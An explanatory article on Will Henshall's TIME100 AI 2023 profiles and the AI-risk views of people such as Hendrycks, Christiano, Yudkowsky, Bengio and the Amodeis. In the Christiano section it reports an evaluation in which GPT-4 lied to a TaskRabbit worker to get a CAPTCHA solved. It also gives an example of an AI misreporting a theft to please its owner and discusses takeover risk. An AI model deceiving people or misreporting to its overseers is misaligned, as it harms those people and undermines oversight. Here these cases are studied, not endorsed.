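# Will Henshall's profiles for the TIME100 AI list

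## The TIME100 AI list and Henshall's part in it

The TIME100 AI is the American news magazine TIME's yearly list of the 100 people it judges most influential in artificial intelligence (AI). TIME published the first list on 7 September 2023, with a profile of each person or pair, usually a few hundred words long. Will Henshall, then an editorial fellow at the magazine, helped run the project and wrote several of the profiles. Some of his subjects worked outside the AI companies and warned that the technology could end in catastrophe. Others ran those companies, and a few, such as Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, both helped run one and warned of the danger.

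TIME sorted the 100 people into four groups: leaders, innovators, shapers and thinkers. The leaders are mostly chief executives, founders and investors, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. The innovators include artists, writers and musicians, as well as founders who apply AI in fields such as medicine. The shapers are mostly legislators, officials, campaigners and policy staff at AI companies, and the thinkers are mostly researchers. TIME's web page for the list, *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023), has 97 entries because three of them cover pairs: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, the philanthropists Romesh and Sunil Wadhwani, and the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

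The Daily Tribune, a Philippine newspaper that printed the names, reported that 43 of the 100 were corporate leaders or founders and 41 were women or nonbinary people. People from the same company could appear in different groups. OpenAI had two leaders (Altman and its president, Greg Brockman), one shaper (Anna Makanju, who ran its global affairs) and two thinkers (the scientists Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike). Google DeepMind also had five people and Anthropic had three, so the three laboratories held 13 of the 100 places.

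### How TIME says it chose

In *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, published the day the list came out, TIME's editor in chief, Sam Jacobs (2023), wrote that the magazine's editors and reporters spent months taking recommendations from dozens of sources. The staff cut the resulting hundreds of nominations to 100 and interviewed nearly everyone on the list. Naina Bajekal, the executive editor in charge, said she had wanted a mix of industry leaders at the front of the boom, people outside their companies working on the ethics of AI, and innovators around the world trying to use it to address social problems.

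That describes a process more than a standard. Jacobs does not name any of the dozens of sources, give a measure of influence, or explain how the staff weighed, for example, a chief executive against a content moderator who organises a union (the list has both). Bajekal's three aims also favour variety, so the people on the list are not necessarily more influential than everyone left off. The interviews matter more than the nominations for anyone reading the profiles as evidence of what people believed, because most subjects could give their views directly to a TIME reporter. The reporter still had to choose which views to include in a profile of a few hundred words.

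### The year behind the list

ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention, and by early February 2023 it had more than 100 million users. That month TIME put generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or video, on its cover. In March the magazine ran an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers to warn that powerful AI could wipe out humanity. He called for a total halt to the development of such systems. The essay came up at a White House press briefing, though a decade earlier one like it would probably have stayed within a small circle of specialists.

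At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence warning, here called the extinction statement. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 500 prominent academics and industry leaders signed it, according to TIME's profile of Dan Hendrycks, who founded the centre. Altman was one of the signatories.

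The statement's brevity helps explain how so many people could agree to it. It gives no probability or date, does not explain how AI would cause extinction, and proposes no policy. A signatory could think the chance of extinction was one in two or one in a thousand, and could want to stop building powerful AI or to build it first. A signature is therefore weak evidence of what a person thought beyond the claim that the risk deserved serious attention. The profiles are useful partly because, in several of them, the subject gives a numerical estimate of the danger or says what should happen next.

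TIME published a special issue online within days of the statement, with a cover about whether AI might mean the end of humanity. The list followed three months later. In his introduction, Jacobs looked back on this run of covers and quoted Altman, who had told the magazine in June that he was very optimistic and also ready for things to go "super wrong".

### Three terms the profiles rely on

The first is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In its profile of Legg, TIME defines it as an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. This definition excludes manual work, and because "practically any" is imprecise, people can disagree about when a system has reached AGI. That is one reason forecasts of AGI are hard to compare. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997. Legg came up with it independently in 2002, and he and his former boss Ben Goertzel popularized it.

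Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, though TIME's writers did not always describe it the same way. In the print version of the Amodei profile, TIME (2023) explains the term as ensuring that AI systems are "aligned" with human values. In the Yudkowsky profile, TIME (2023) describes it more narrowly as making sure that AI systems do what their creators want. A system that faithfully carried out a malicious owner's wishes would meet the second description but not the first. Legg's safety team at DeepMind worked on something close to the second, and also aimed to prevent a catastrophe from an AI that develops harmful goals of its own.

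Competitive pressure is the incentive for companies or states to spend less on safety to avoid falling behind rivals. Suppose two companies are each close to releasing a new model. If one takes an extra six months to test it, the other reaches customers first and may then attract investors too. Each company might be glad to take the six months if the other did the same, but neither can count on that, so both release early. The argument doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions, so it appeals to people who think well of the individuals involved but still expect a bad result. States compete for military advantage instead of market share, and no higher government can impose a common rule on them. Hendrycks called competitive pressures the largest risk factor.

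### Henshall at the magazine

TIME's page for his articles, *Will Henshall*, describes him as an editorial fellow who covered technology with a focus on AI. By June 2023 he was writing about Senator Chuck Schumer's proposal that AI systems should be able to explain their outputs, and about how hard that would be. He also covered other subjects that summer, testing the claims of weather apps, comparing alternatives to Twitter and advising readers to be sceptical of a supposed breakthrough in superconductors.

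Several of his pieces that July and August covered companies and questions that came up again in the profiles. He introduced readers to xAI, Elon Musk's new company, and to Claude 2, Anthropic's latest model. On 2 August he argued that AI progress was unlikely to slow down, because it depended predictably on computing power, data and algorithms. When Jacobs introduced the list, he cited Henshall's charts of that progress to support his own view that speed was the most important thing to understand about AI.

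After September, Henshall wrote more about policy. He reported for TIME on President Biden's executive order on AI, the British AI Safety Summit, the European Union's AI Act, and Altman's brief removal from OpenAI in November. The following March, he wrote that governments and companies were relying on safety tests that were far from ready. He knew the subject and followed the safety debate closely, though he had covered AI for only a few months when the first list appeared.

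His part in the list went beyond writing. A republished copy of the 2023 list credits Bajekal as lead editor and Andrew R. Chow, Henshall, Ayesha Javed and Billy Perrigo as the project team. Jacobs confirms Bajekal's role, but that copy is the only source for the other four names. TIME's bylines are consistent with it, as the four journalists wrote or shared 27 of the 47 profiles of leaders and innovators. Chow has 15, Perrigo six, Henshall five and Javed two, with one profile counted for both Henshall and Perrigo. There is no record of what each team member did apart from writing, including how much say Henshall had over who made the list.

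### Which profiles are his

The evidence that Henshall wrote particular profiles is strongest for the leaders and innovators, where TIME prints the writer's name under each entry. He has sole credit for Lila Ibrahim, Brockman, Daniel Gross and Andrew Hopkins, and he and Perrigo share credit for the Amodeis.

The evidence that Will Henshall wrote the Legg profile is nearly as strong. TIME ends the article by inviting readers to write to him, which is how it usually gives an author's contact details. The profile also opens with Ibrahim's recollection of her talks with Legg, and Henshall was the reporter who profiled Ibrahim.

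For three other profiles, the credit to Henshall comes from sources outside TIME. Encyclopedia references name Henshall as the author of the profiles of Hendrycks and of Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Pablo Stafforini's large online bibliography has an entry for Henshall (2023), *TIME100 AI 2023*, on Jess Whittlestone, a policy researcher whom TIME placed in neither of the two usual camps on AI risk. These credits are second-hand but probably right, because people who compile references normally copy the author's name from the article itself.

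| Subject | Post in 2023 | Group | Co-author | Basis for the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario and Daniela Amodei | Chief executive and president, Anthropic | Leaders | Billy Perrigo | TIME byline |
| Lila Ibrahim | Chief operating officer, Google DeepMind | Leaders | None | TIME byline |
| Greg Brockman | Co-founder and president, OpenAI | Leaders | None | TIME byline |
| Daniel Gross | Entrepreneur and investor | Leaders | None | TIME byline |
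| Andrew Hopkins | Founder and chief executive, Exscientia | Innovators | None | TIME byline |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder and chief AGI scientist, Google DeepMind | Thinkers | None known | Contact line in TIME |
| Dan Hendrycks | Executive director, Center for AI Safety | Shapers | None known | Encyclopedia reference |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | Thinkers | None known | Encyclopedia reference |
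| Jess Whittlestone | Head of AI policy, Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Shapers | None known | Stafforini's bibliography |

The table may be incomplete, because it is unconfirmed who profiled most of the other shapers and thinkers. These include Yudkowsky, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the members of Congress Anna Eshoo and Ted Lieu, and Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission, all of whom a reader might expect Henshall to have covered. Three of the shapers certainly had other writers. Chow profiled Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, Perrigo profiled Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's AI taskforce, and Yasmeen Serhan profiled Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister.

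The print edition doesn't settle the matter either. The library of the Czech Academy of Sciences catalogues the Amodei pages, from the issue dated 9 October 2023, under 18 writers, as Henshall, Perrigo and colleagues (2023). After the first two, the names are in alphabetical order. The library lists the same 18 for the opening pages of the innovators section, on the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, as Perrigo, Bergengruen and colleagues (2023). There, only Perrigo, who wrote the Chiang profile, is out of alphabetical order. Most likely, whoever wrote the opening profile is listed first, followed by everyone else who contributed to the package. That supports the joint byline on the Amodei profile but can't link Henshall to any later profile. The list also omits at least two contributors, Anna Gordon and Jamie Ducharme, who both have bylines on the web version.

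His TIME author page doesn't show which profiles he wrote either. In late September 2023 it listed his ordinary articles from that month and the summer but none of the profiles, not even those that carry his name elsewhere on the site, so a profile's absence from the page is not evidence that he didn't write it.

TIME has published a new list every year since. *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2024* (2024) appeared on 5 September, the date on that year's profile of Anthropic's chief executive, *Dario Amodei* (2024). *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025) came a year later, and the fourth list appeared on 27 August 2026, with profiles such as *Jack Clark* (2026). No evidence links Henshall to any of these three lists, though he could have written a profile for the 2024 list before he left TIME. About half of the 2024 profiles have a known author, and he is not among them.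 The latest article in which TIME describes him as a fellow, a piece on the protein designer David Baker, is dated 2 May 2024. In July he joined Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on AI risk.

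## Researchers and advocates outside the AI companies

Hendrycks, Christiano and Whittlestone all worked mainly outside the AI companies in 2023, as did Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. Henshall probably wrote Bengio's profile too. It opens by calling Bengio "one of the most important AI researchers of the past three decades", a description that the philosophy festival HowTheLightGetsIn attributes to Henshall on its speaker page, *It’s very challenging psychologically to realize that what you’ve been working for*.

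### Hendrycks on competition

In 2021 Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, predicted on an online forum that Elon Musk would rejoin "the fight to build safe advanced AI" in 2023. Musk launched xAI in July 2023, and Hendrycks became its safety adviser. The role was awkward for him because he edits the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, which had responded to the first reports of the company by warning that it would probably increase competition between developers and leave less time and attention for safety.

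Hendrycks told TIME that the warning still stood. He expected xAI to become a "top-tier" company whatever he did, because Musk had so much money, and he preferred to be there advising on safety. He had emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior employee, to ask how xAI planned to approach safety, and that led to his recruitment. When he first met Musk, he brought up competitive pressure, and Musk "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race."

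This was a good reason to join only if an adviser can delay a risky release. Otherwise, xAI benefits from a respected safety researcher's reputation and the race goes on as before. Hendrycks's own theory gives some reason to doubt that an adviser can do this, since competitive pressure affects well-meaning people too, and Musk's agreement would be hard to keep once a rival was about to release a better model. Hendrycks seems to have accepted this, because he looked to governments or international institutions for the remedy. He held no equity in xAI and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. That removed any financial reward for approving a rushed release, though an adviser may still hold back criticism to keep his access.

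His papers from the same year support the profile and describe a mechanism it omits. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (March 2023), he compared competition between AI systems to evolution. Companies and armies keep the systems that perform best and drop the rest. Systems that act with little human supervision will often perform best, because waiting for a person is slow. Control can therefore pass to AI through a series of decisions that each look sensible, even if no laboratory skips a safety test. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023), which he wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, treats the AI race as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, organisational failures and AI systems that escape human control.

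Whittlestone reached a similar conclusion about what companies would do if left to themselves. According to the abstract of Henshall's profile in Stafforini's bibliography, she thought that the companies' voluntary commitments to responsible development were not enough and that they needed more outside scrutiny. Seven companies had made such commitments at the White House in July 2023. Companies are least likely to keep a voluntary promise when doing so means falling behind a company that has promised less, which is the situation Hendrycks worried about.

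The abstract is machine-written, so it is a guide to her position but not her wording. That position is consistent with her earlier publications. In 2021 she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments measure and monitor AI systems themselves instead of relying on developers for information. According to the abstract, she also calls for a balance between near-term and long-term risks. She and Carina Prunkl had argued in 2020 that this division conflates several questions, including how soon a harm might come, how certain it is and how extreme it would be. A harm can be both extreme and near, which is hard to express if extreme risks are only ever called "long-term".

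### What Hendrycks's 80% means

Hendrycks thought rivalry between companies mattered less than rivalry between states. "The corporate labs are potentially a bit of a distraction," he said. He expected armed forces to notice AI's military value as the technology improved, and an international arms race to follow unless states coordinated strongly. He estimated an 80% chance that such a race would lead to a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity.

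This is a conditional probability. It applies only if the arms race happens, so it isn't a forecast that humanity has an 80% chance of catastrophe. An overall forecast has two parts:

overall risk = (chance of a race × risk with a race) + (chance of no race × risk without one)

The profile gives no figure for the chance of an arms race or for the risk without one, so a reader can't work out Hendrycks's overall estimate from it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a race is 50% and the risk without one is 10%. The case with a race then contributes 0.5 × 80%, or 40 percentage points, and the case without one adds 5, for a total of 45%. If the chance of a race were 90%, the case with a race would contribute 72 points on its own.

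The wording also leaves unclear whether the catastrophe would kill most people or only could. A war fought with AI-controlled weapons, for example, might be capable of killing most people and still leave most of them alive. The end of the profile suggests that Hendrycks had the worse outcome in mind. He expected to work for another 20 years at most, by which time either AI would have automated his job or he and everyone else would be dead.

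By 2025 Hendrycks was thinking more about how to survive the rivalry than how to prevent it. In March of that year he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, both of whom had also been on TIME's 2023 list. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state on the way to overwhelming power through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres. The fear of sabotage should then discourage any state from racing for dominance, much as the fear of retaliation discourages nuclear attack. The paper calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction. It requires less trust than the coordination Hendrycks hoped for in 2023, but states must be able to see what their rivals are building and judge correctly when it has become dangerous. Hendrycks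 still directs the Center for AI Safety.

### Christiano and learning from human feedback

Christiano is best known for his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that most chatbot makers now use. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying different actions and receiving a numerical reward for the successful ones. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but no one can write a formula for a helpful answer, so RLHF bases the reward on people's judgements.

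For a chatbot, the process starts with a model that can already produce text. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. After many such comparisons, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. It gives each answer a score, r, and the usual formula turns the scores of answers A and B into a probability:

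P(a person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose each half the time. If A scores one point more than B, it predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time, and a three-point lead raises that to 95%. The developers then train the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Because the reward model does the scoring, the chatbot can learn from far more answers than people could read.

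Paul Christiano led the research for *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), according to a page about him by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Henshall also profiled two of his co-authors, Legg and Dario Amodei. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons of short video clips, so no one had to define a backflip in code.

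RLHF's weakness is that it rewards whatever people judge to be good, so a wrong answer that reads well can beat a correct one. This problem gets worse as AI takes on work that people can't check. Christiano knew this, and his team at OpenAI had begun studying tasks in which people needed AI's help to judge the result. He defended RLHF as a necessary first step, arguing that it is hard to make progress on more difficult alignment problems before putting the basic solutions into practice. Critics point out that RLHF also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, which added to the competition that Hendrycks feared. When the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano about this in the autumn of 2023, including whether he regretted inventing the method, Christiano stood by the work.

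Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021. Several other people left at about the same time, some of them to found Anthropic. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session that spring, he said he left because he wanted to work on "more conceptual/theoretical issues in alignment", had long expected to return to them, and didn't think OpenAI was the best place to do it. He still recommended the company to people who wanted to do applied alignment work.

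His new organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), began with a problem that RLHF alone can't solve. In one example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while the owner watches through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI has detected the theft, but the owner sees a diamond and would reward the answer "it's still there". Training on the owner's approval would teach the AI to report what the owner would believe. ARC looked for a training method that would make the AI report what it had detected.

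ARC also tested existing models. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC's evaluators checked whether the model could acquire money and computing power and make copies of itself. They found it ineffective at doing this on its own. In one exercise, the model got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs, after telling him it was a person with a vision impairment. The story spread widely, but the evaluators had helped the model with several steps, so it is better evidence that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie than that it could carry out a plan alone. The tests may also have understated the model's abilities, because ARC used an early version and could not give it extra training for the task. The evaluation team became an independent nonprofit, METR, in December 2023, and Christiano is no longer affiliated with it.

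In April 2024 Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST. His page at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, now describes him as ARC's executive director and a technical adviser to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the institute's successor. By 2026 he had also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, his former employer.

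### How Christiano and Yudkowsky put numbers on the danger

In April 2023, five months before the list came out, Christiano published probability estimates that vary widely with the question. He gave a 22% chance that people would build AI systems that take over. He put the chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete at 20%, with 11 points from a takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within the same ten years.

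Christiano's 46% is much higher than his other figures because it adds together the 22% for takeover, 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dictatorship. He estimated that most people would survive in half of the takeover cases. A journalist who asked him for his probability of "doom" could have printed 20%, 22% or 46% without misquoting him. He also warned that the numbers were unstable, and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another with no new evidence. Hendrycks's 80% is four times Christiano's 20%, but only Hendrycks was assuming an arms race.

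Yudkowsky was far more pessimistic than either of them. TIME's profile of him reported that he saw a 99% chance of AI wiping out humanity, though it is unconfirmed whether Henshall wrote it. In his March essay for the magazine, Yudkowsky had claimed that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. For the overall chance to be 99%, he must also have thought it nearly certain that someone would build one, which leaves a successful worldwide halt within the remaining 1%. His campaign for a halt makes sense despite those odds, because it targeted the one condition he thought people could still change.

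The profile describes his earlier announcement less carefully. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was adopting a strategy of "Death With Dignity". TIME reported that he put the chance of human survival at 0% and added that this was no April Fools' joke. But the post carried an April Fools' label, and in its closing questions and answers Yudkowsky first agreed that it was a joke, then told readers to work out for themselves what was true. He was plainly serious about the despair but deliberately ambiguous about how much of it he was announcing, and the profile leaves that out.

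Yudkowsky proposed measuring dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, and joked about a project that doubles humanity's chances "from 0% to 0%", where the zeros are very small numbers rounded down. On his scale, each doubling of the odds counts equally, so going from a 0.5% to a 1% chance of survival is worth about as much as going from 25% to 40%. Someone who is almost sure of losing therefore still has a reason to try. Readers would have trouble guessing this from TIME's statement that he had "admitted defeat".

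TIME cited the fact that MIRI doesn't match its employees' retirement contributions as proof that the post was serious. But the spokesperson explained that AI would disrupt the future "for worse or for better" so much that ordinary retirement planning made no sense, so someone who expected AI to make everyone rich could follow the same policy.

The difference in wording matters most for the passage on airstrikes. According to the profile, Yudkowsky proposed international agreements that would let governments "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if someone violated them. That sounds like enforcement against countries that had signed them, but in the essay he was discussing a country outside the agreement. He wanted governments to fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and he wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large AI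 training runs. The profile quotes him accurately, but its paraphrase makes the proposal milder than it was.

TIME's account of Yudkowsky's change of direction holds up better. He said he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void" when he went on the crypto podcast Bankless in February 2023, and that he "doubled down" when people listened. He then appeared on a podcast hosted by the Republican congressman Dan Crenshaw and gave a TED talk. MIRI made public communication and policy its main work in January 2024. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title includes a condition, that someone builds it, which the 99% figure omits. In issue 421 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark described a MIRI paper on the technical tools for slowing or stopping AI. The institute had therefore moved from demanding a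 halt to working out what one would require.

Other campaigners were more hopeful about governments. Stuart Russell said in his TIME profile that expressions of concern such as the March open letter calling for a pause had made governments receptive to the case for safety. CHAI, the Berkeley research centre he founded, reprinted the passage in its notice *100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023).

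### Bengio's change of mind

Yoshua Bengio spent his career building the technology he came to fear. His 2003 work on predicting the next word in a text helped lay the foundations for today's language models. He described his reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral", and it took him all winter and much of the spring to adjust. In *Yoshua Bengio*, he told TIME that it was like learning you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone".

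The day after publication, TIME corrected the profile to say that Bengio had first spoken publicly about the risks in March, not May. The original date would have made him look like a follower of Geoffrey Hinton, with whom he shared the 2018 Turing Award and who left Google at the start of May to warn about AI. The correction supports Bengio's statement that the two men reached much the same conclusions "without talking to each other". This makes their agreement somewhat stronger evidence for those conclusions, although they had seen the same models and shared much of the same training.

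Both men expected AI to outperform humans at all tasks within 5 to 20 years, between 2028 and 2043. The range is hard to use without knowing how confident they were in it. Christiano instead gave Patel probabilities of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He was also predicting a more demanding milestone, an AI able to build a Dyson sphere, which is a vast structure for capturing the sun's energy. In the October 2023 essay summarised in Journal of Democracy's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio stressed the near end of his range, warning that superhuman AI could emerge within the next few years with no guarantee that people could control it.

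He also worried about more immediate dangers, and told TIME that AI could interfere with elections by the next US presidential election. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary, though nothing suggests the calls changed the result.

Unlike Hendrycks and Yudkowsky, Bengio didn't give a probability of catastrophe in his profile. He told TIME that the situation "looks desperate for humanity", but he asked what he could do about the risk, and said that if people could make bad outcomes ten times less likely, they should. This reasoning works for almost any starting estimate. A tenfold cut takes a 50% risk to 5% and a 1% risk to 0.1%, and either reduction would be worth a great deal of effort if the harm were human extinction. The reasoning leaves open which research or policy could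 achieve such a cut, and how much of AI's benefit to give up for it.

Bengio also said he intended to move his own work towards technical safety research, and in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system designed to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. He hopes developers could use it to check the actions of more autonomous systems and block the dangerous ones. He has also chaired the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries, published in January 2025 and February 2026.

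## Leaders of the companies that build AI

Unlike Bengio, several of the executives Henshall profiled were worried about AI before they founded or joined a company to build it. The usual defence is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so people who take the danger seriously should be among the first to build it.

### The Amodeis and their theory of change

Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with five other former OpenAI employees. According to the printed profile in TIME, they believed that their approach to alignment was safer and more responsible than that of the other leading laboratories. The profile describes two of their methods, mechanistic interpretability and Constitutional AI. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a model's internal activity to work out what it is doing, because the text it writes may not reflect how it reached an answer. In Constitutional AI,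 a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, and an AI's judgements then replace many of the human comparisons that RLHF needs. TIME wrote that Anthropic had built both methods into Claude 2, but that is only really true of Constitutional AI, because in 2023 interpretability was a way of studying models, mostly small ones.

TIME found the siblings "diplomatic" about why they left OpenAI. They suggested that they had a different vision for AI safety. Later accounts are more specific. Fortune's *Dario and Daniela Amodei* attributes the departure to concern that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft would compromise safety. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026) carries a Chinese translation of a long report by The Information, a technology news site that interviewed Anthropic's investors and staff. According to the report, Dario Amodei had long feared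 that Sam Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI. Before OpenAI began training GPT-3, his safety team also worried that the model might reach AGI, which delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months. GPT-3 came nowhere near AGI. The episode suggests that Amodei would accept an expensive delay for the sake of caution, and that his team could badly overestimate how close the danger was.

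Anthropic soon needed rich partners of its own. Fortune reports that Amazon invested $8 billion and Google $2 billion. If a large investor can influence a lab's priorities, Anthropic has taken that risk too, though it has spread the risk across more than one investor.

Dario Amodei justified Anthropic by saying that its existence "hopefully causes other organizations to become more like us", which he called part of the company's theory of change. For this to work, Anthropic has to adopt a safety measure, show that a company can adopt it and still succeed, and make rivals look careless if they don't follow. Few rivals would copy a laboratory with weak models, so Anthropic must also keep its models close to the best available, and the problems with the theory begin with that requirement.

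In Henshall's profile, Brockman responds to a question about Anthropic by saying that it and OpenAI are "pursuing very similar strategies" and adding, "So I guess it tells you something." He may have meant that Anthropic's founders had ended up doing what they left OpenAI to avoid. But Amodei's theory also predicts similar strategies, with OpenAI as the company that changed, and Brockman's remark doesn't show which one did.

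Henshall and colleagues noted that in 2023 the Amodeis said less than other prominent AI figures about AI's potential benefits. Dario Amodei's later essays discuss those benefits more. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential, and that he asserts, without arguing for it, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. But according to 凤凰网, Amodei rejected a proposal this year for a publicity campaign about benefits such as drug discovery, saying that this time the question was closer to one of human survival. He has also put the chance of a very, very bad outcome from AI at 25%. Such outcomes could include much more than extinction, so the figure may be more comparable to Christiano's 46% for lasting damage to humanity's future than to his 22% for an AI takeover.

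### Legg's two forecasts for 2028

According to TIME's profile of Legg, he wanted job applicants at DeepMind to know what they were getting into, and he talked openly with them about how soon AGI might arrive and what it might do. His stated reason was mainly to help him choose colleagues. Many people found such talk "completely bonkers", and he wanted to see how comfortable an applicant was thinking beyond the current state of the art. A company that hires this way will collect people who take AGI seriously, most of whom will presumably want to work on it. By 2023 about 600 people, a quarter of DeepMind's staff, had joined an internal AGI community that Legg started.

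In a 2011 interview on the site LessWrong, Shane Legg forecast a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He told TIME that he had first made this forecast a decade or so earlier, when he was a software engineer and had just read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He had not changed his mind since. He said that Hinton and Bengio had once thought him "pretty crazy" but no longer did.

The date is now at most two years away, and the forecast looks far less eccentric than it once did. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years, AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. But programming is only one kind of cognitive work, and TIME's definition of AGI requires practically all kinds.

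Legg also estimated a 70% chance that by 2028 he and others would have solved the problem that his safety team was working on. The two forecasts share a date, so a reader can combine them. If they were independent, the chance of having AGI by 2028 without a solution would be

0.5 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.15, or 15%.

The two outcomes probably aren't independent. Rapid progress in AI could bring AGI early and leave less time for safety work, or it could supply better tools for that work. Without assuming independence, the two estimates put the chance of both anywhere from 0% to 30%. None of these figures is a forecast of catastrophe, since an unsolved problem may not end in disaster and AGI may come after 2028.

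Legg defended his optimism by arguing that early researchers had expected great difficulty in getting AI to understand human values, that later work had dealt with this and other problems, and that many pessimists had not revised their views. He has a point about understanding, since a modern chatbot can explain in detail why people would object to a given action. Pessimists reply that an AI can know what people value without acting on it, much as the AI in ARC's stolen-diamond example knows about the theft but doesn't report it.

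Shortly before Google released its Gemini model, Legg acknowledged that its developers at DeepMind had used much the same range of alignment techniques as everyone else. He thought they might need "more interesting" ones a generation or two later. Google has released several generations of Gemini since, so by his timetable they may already need those new techniques.

In the profile, Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, makes the opposing case. The institute's polling in July 2023 found that 62% of Americans were concerned about AI and 21% were excited. Colson argued that the risks, which Legg acknowledged were enormous, justified halting the development of ever more powerful systems. The poll measures public opinion, so it is weak support for a claim about danger. Colson's argument about the risks is harder to answer because it uses Legg's own beliefs. Legg apparently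 accepted a 30% chance of missing the deadline because he thought the possible future was "much, much better", but someone who gives more weight to the potential loss could accept all his numbers and still want to stop.

### Ibrahim, Brockman, Gross and Hopkins

Lila Ibrahim told TIME that conversations with Legg led her to worry about her children's future. Her twins were about seven when she interviewed to become DeepMind's first chief operating officer in 2017, a process that took more than 50 hours, according to Fortune (2026). She joined the next year because she thought there was no better place to build AI responsibly. The Amodeis had similar reasons for starting a new laboratory, while she hoped to influence an existing one from inside.

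Lila Ibrahim still considers human extinction from AI possible. *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out humanity are "not zero"* (Royle, 2026) reported that view in August, though that phrase could describe even a very small risk. Three weeks later, TIME's *Lila Ibrahim* (2026) described the job she started in January, chief AI readiness officer. She tries to anticipate what AI will be able to do, has her teams study the implications, and works with governments' AI safety institutes on tests and policy. "We're never going to have as much time to prepare as now," she said. Ayesha Javed's entry mentions high stakes and the need to reduce risks, but not extinction. Ibrahim has kept her place through an upheaval at DeepMind, where, Fortune reported, Demis Hassabis had just moved from chief executive to a more advisory role.

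TIME's *Greg Brockman* describes how Brockman worked 60 to 100 hours a week at OpenAI and spent about 80% of that time writing code. He also looked for obstacles whose removal would speed up the whole company, because even an engineer who does the work of ten can only double the output of a team of ten. He spent the rest of his time on big questions, including safety, which the profile treats mainly as a question of when to release a model.

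His answer was iterative deployment, which he called the most important decision in OpenAI's history. OpenAI would release increasingly powerful models as it developed them, see what went wrong, fix it, and apply the lessons to the next model. He argued that the alternative was to build an AGI in private and only then deploy something for the first time. "Are you gonna get that right?" he asked. His argument is strong if early mistakes are small enough to recover from and resemble the later, dangerous ones, but weaker if a model behaves well until it is capable enough to do otherwise. Each release also shows rivals what is possible, which adds to the competition Hendrycks warned about.

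Brockman has since become the main builder of OpenAI's computing capacity. Although he favors releasing AI gradually, he buys computing capacity in very large amounts. Lisa Su, who runs the chip company AMD, told Fortune (2025) that most partnerships start small and grow in stages but that Brockman wanted a huge commitment at once.

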